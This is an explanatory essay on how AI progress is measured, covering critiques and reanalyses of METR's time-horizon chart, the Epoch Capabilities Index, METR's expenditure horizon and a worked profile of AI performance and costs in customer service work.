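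A chart of the share of METR's tasks that each model completes is roughly a straight line, with a bend in 2024, while a chart of the same results as horizons curves steeply upward. Each gain of about six percentage points in the share goes with one doubling of the horizon. Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If each step up in difficulty triples that time, a model that gains one step of ability every year will have a horizon that triples every year.

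In a comment on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a METR employee agreed with part of this. The trend is exponential because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. But the trend is still a finding, because models could have stopped solving longer tasks. Hours are also a meaningful unit to employers, who pay for them.

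Lewis is right that the chart is good evidence that the length of software task models complete half the time doubles every few months, but not that AI is becoming exponentially more capable. Stretching the axis would not change the order in which METR ranks models or the date when a model passes a chosen threshold. It could change whether one advance was twice as large as another, or whether progress has sped up.

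Win-or-tie rates have a similar problem because they depend on both the size of the difference in quality and how well graders can detect it. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will choose Alice nearly every time, while one who can detect only a 50% difference will often choose Bob. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons with professionals may be much better than they are, or it may be slightly better and judged by graders who notice small differences.

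### Refitting METR's data

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's reanalysis found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to 30. When they fitted success curves that allow for this, models with time horizons of four and 15 minutes had similar success rates at every task length.

Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for current estimates. But the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, and longer tasks may not follow the same curve. If the curve has another flat stretch beyond that point, a small improvement could again look like a large one.

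Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that isn't measured in time. After rescaling, METR's published horizons match these scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the recalculated horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general skill on its tasks, even if describing that skill in minutes is somewhat misleading.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how sensitive the estimates are to analytical choices. Barry focused on Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the test. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under different choices, most of which a careful analyst could defend.

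| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Cap every task's human time at eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Treat every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Correct for errors and leave out public tasks | 5.3 hours |

The third row is paradoxical because the model's 50% horizon would be shorter if it had never failed an easy task. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours. Barry found a large effect of this kind on the 50% horizon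 only for Opus 4.6.

Human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that appear longest are probably too high, since some tasks are in that group only because of a large error. Barry's correction extrapolates beyond the data and could be far off. Even so, all the figures in the table lie within or at the edge of METR's confidence interval, which runs from about five to 66 hours.

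The 80% horizon is even less certain. Barry's alternative curves raised it by up to 100% for recent models. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), concluded that METR had overstated it by roughly a factor of ten because its method does not account for how much difficulty varies among tasks. These two careful reanalyses moved the figure in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to base a staffing decision on it.

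Moss also found that four growth curves fitted the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts. Models would reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 under steady exponential growth, or between July 2028 and March 2032 under one kind of accelerating growth.

### Few tasks and few people

For most of 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Six took two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of these six. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a company that trained on similar contests, even for unrelated reasons, could lengthen its models' horizons considerably.

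METR has since enlarged the suite, but people have timed few of the longer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks with human times in the two collections of longer tasks, and only 27 take more than an hour. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers could spare the month it would take.

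Witkin adds that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the main source of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions that models may have memorized. Barry checked this for METR by removing the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, so memorization probably doesn't explain the trend. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

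Witkin's strongest complaint is about the people whose times served as the human baseline. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. The study used about three successful attempts for each longer task.

METR offset this with bonuses. Someone earning $75 an hour on a task that took people two hours on average would receive $75 extra for succeeding and another $150 for being the fastest. With three people on a task, an average worker has a one-in-three chance of the second bonus, so it is worth $50 to them on average, or 40 minutes' pay. The incentive to hurry was therefore weak except for people who expected to be fastest.

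ErnestScribbler's variations on the human times showed that errors of this kind affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend. But most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and Kwa concedes a point made by a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

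### Combining many tests into one index

One response to the faults of a single test is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have taken only a minority of the tests. Lewis gives its formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the logistic curve that METR also uses. With α = 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so their capabilities are three units apart. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the known scores together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150.

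The index predicts time horizons fairly well. By the rule of thumb Naam uses, the 20 points between those two models would mean four doublings of the 80% horizon, a 16-fold increase. But the index is a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. Hong notes that its two top-scoring models were among the six that fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

Averaging many tests reduces the effect of a faulty question or a lucky run, but it can't remove a bias that the tests share. Suppose eight of ten equally weighted tests cover programming and two cover customer service. If a model gains ten points on each programming test and none on customer service, its average rises by eight points. A call center manager who relied on that average would expect an improvement in customer service that hadn't happened.

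The index's units also depend on which curve Epoch fits to the scores. Epoch uses the logistic curve by convention, but Lewis reports that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits just as well. The choice matters little for the overall picture, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, but it matters more for claims about whether progress has accelerated.

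The index and the time horizon both show progress accelerating in 2024, and Lewis suspects that this comes partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time developers released reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. In METR's suite, the acceleration occurs roughly where models finish the very short tasks and start on the longer collection. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because models may also have improved faster, but it weakens the argument that the two measures confirm each other.

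### Money as the unit

Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already know why a dollar or a job matters. METR has tried a measure of this kind, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

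METR measured the expenditure horizons of six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. The six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5's apparent gains were noise.

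The expenditure horizon counts the cost of experiments and gives partial credit, unlike a pass-or-fail test. But it covers only one programming contest, and its estimate of human cost rests on a few people's recollections. A cut in a model's price would also lengthen its expenditure horizon without making the model more capable. An employer might welcome that, but a researcher tracking capability would have to correct for it.

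### METR's defense and its warnings

The main argument for the time horizon is still that ordinary benchmarks stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Lee's example is MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores then stalled near 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The time horizon puts GPT-2, at two seconds, and GPT-5, at three hours, on the same scale, and an error of a factor of two is small compared with that range.

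Kwa, defending the chart for METR, considers the growth rate and its extrapolation the important results, not any model's exact horizon. Many uses of the chart go further than that. At one doubling every six or seven months, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If they instead started from 27 hours in November 2026 and kept the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach it around September 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the recent pace continues.

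Kwa also warns against several uses of the measure. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automated work. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. To calculate how much time AI saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking.

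None of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, so a three-year time horizon would have no clear meaning for customer support or for a job that depends on a manager's feedback.

### What a profile would report

A profile of an occupation would list separately the quantities that a single score combines. It would start with the success rate for each kind of work, because these rates can differ as widely as those OpenAI reported for its agents. Each rate should be listed with the model's name, the date, the judge and the information the AI received.

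Reliability needs its own entry, measured by repeating the same task. Cost should include checking and redoing the work. The last entry is the share of the work that people hand over to AI.

The table fills in this profile for a customer service representative, using results from the tests and trials of AI agents in customer support. A dash means none of the tests or trials provides a figure.

| Kind of work | Success rate | Reliability | Cost with checking | Share handed over |
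|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns and bookings by chat | Above 80% (simulated) | Just under 25% for eight successes in a row (GPT-4o, 2024) | Computing only: $0.62 per success (GPT-4o, 2024) | – |
| Guiding a customer through phone repairs by chat | 99.3% (simulated) | – | – | – |
| Requests that depend on a bank's documents | 51.3% (simulated) | 20.6% for four successes in a row (GPT-5.5) | – | – |
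| Phone calls with noise and interruptions | 26 to 38% (simulated) | – | – | – |
| Standardized problems in live chat | 35% finished without staff (Alibaba, 2024) | – | Time only: chats 16.8% shorter with a supervisor | 5.8% of chats |
| Calming upset customers | – | – | – | – |

Eight of the 24 entries have data, two have partial data and 14 have none. Success rates are the best covered because researchers can measure them with simulated customers. Several figures are old, and they come from different models, so the table does not describe any one product.

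A firm can combine the success rates only if it knows its mix of contacts. Suppose one AI system matched the best scores in the table, using 80% for returns and bookings. A shop whose contacts are 70% returns by chat, 20% questions that depend on documents and 10% phone calls would have a success rate of about 70%. A bank with a mix of 10%, 40% and 50%, in the same order, would have a rate of about 47%.

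Costs can be worked out in the same way:

cost per contact = a + q × r + (1 − s) × H

Here a is the price of an AI attempt, q is the share of contacts that someone checks, r is the cost of a check, s is the success rate and H is the cost of a contact that staff handle. Suppose an attempt costs $0.50, a check $1 and a contact that staff handle $5. If staff check everything, the shop pays $3.00 per contact and saves 40%, while the bank pays $4.15 and saves 17%. If they check one contact in ten, the shop saves 58% and the bank 35%. With fewer checks, some mistakes go unnoticed, such as a refund to the wrong person. The formula leaves out their cost, so it overstates these savings.

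The share of work handed over to AI is the hardest entry to compare between firms. The Alibaba figures in the table imply that its AI handled about 2% of all chats without staff, while Klarna reported that its assistant handled two-thirds of contacts. The two companies have different customers and used different definitions.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, which is impractical when a task takes a day but practical for support conversations that take minutes. If an agent handled 300 varied test conversations without a failure, a firm could be about 95% confident that the agent fails in less than 1% of similar conversations. The cost of checking and the rate of repeat contacts are harder for outsiders to estimate, because the firms that use the agents and the companies that sell them hold the records.
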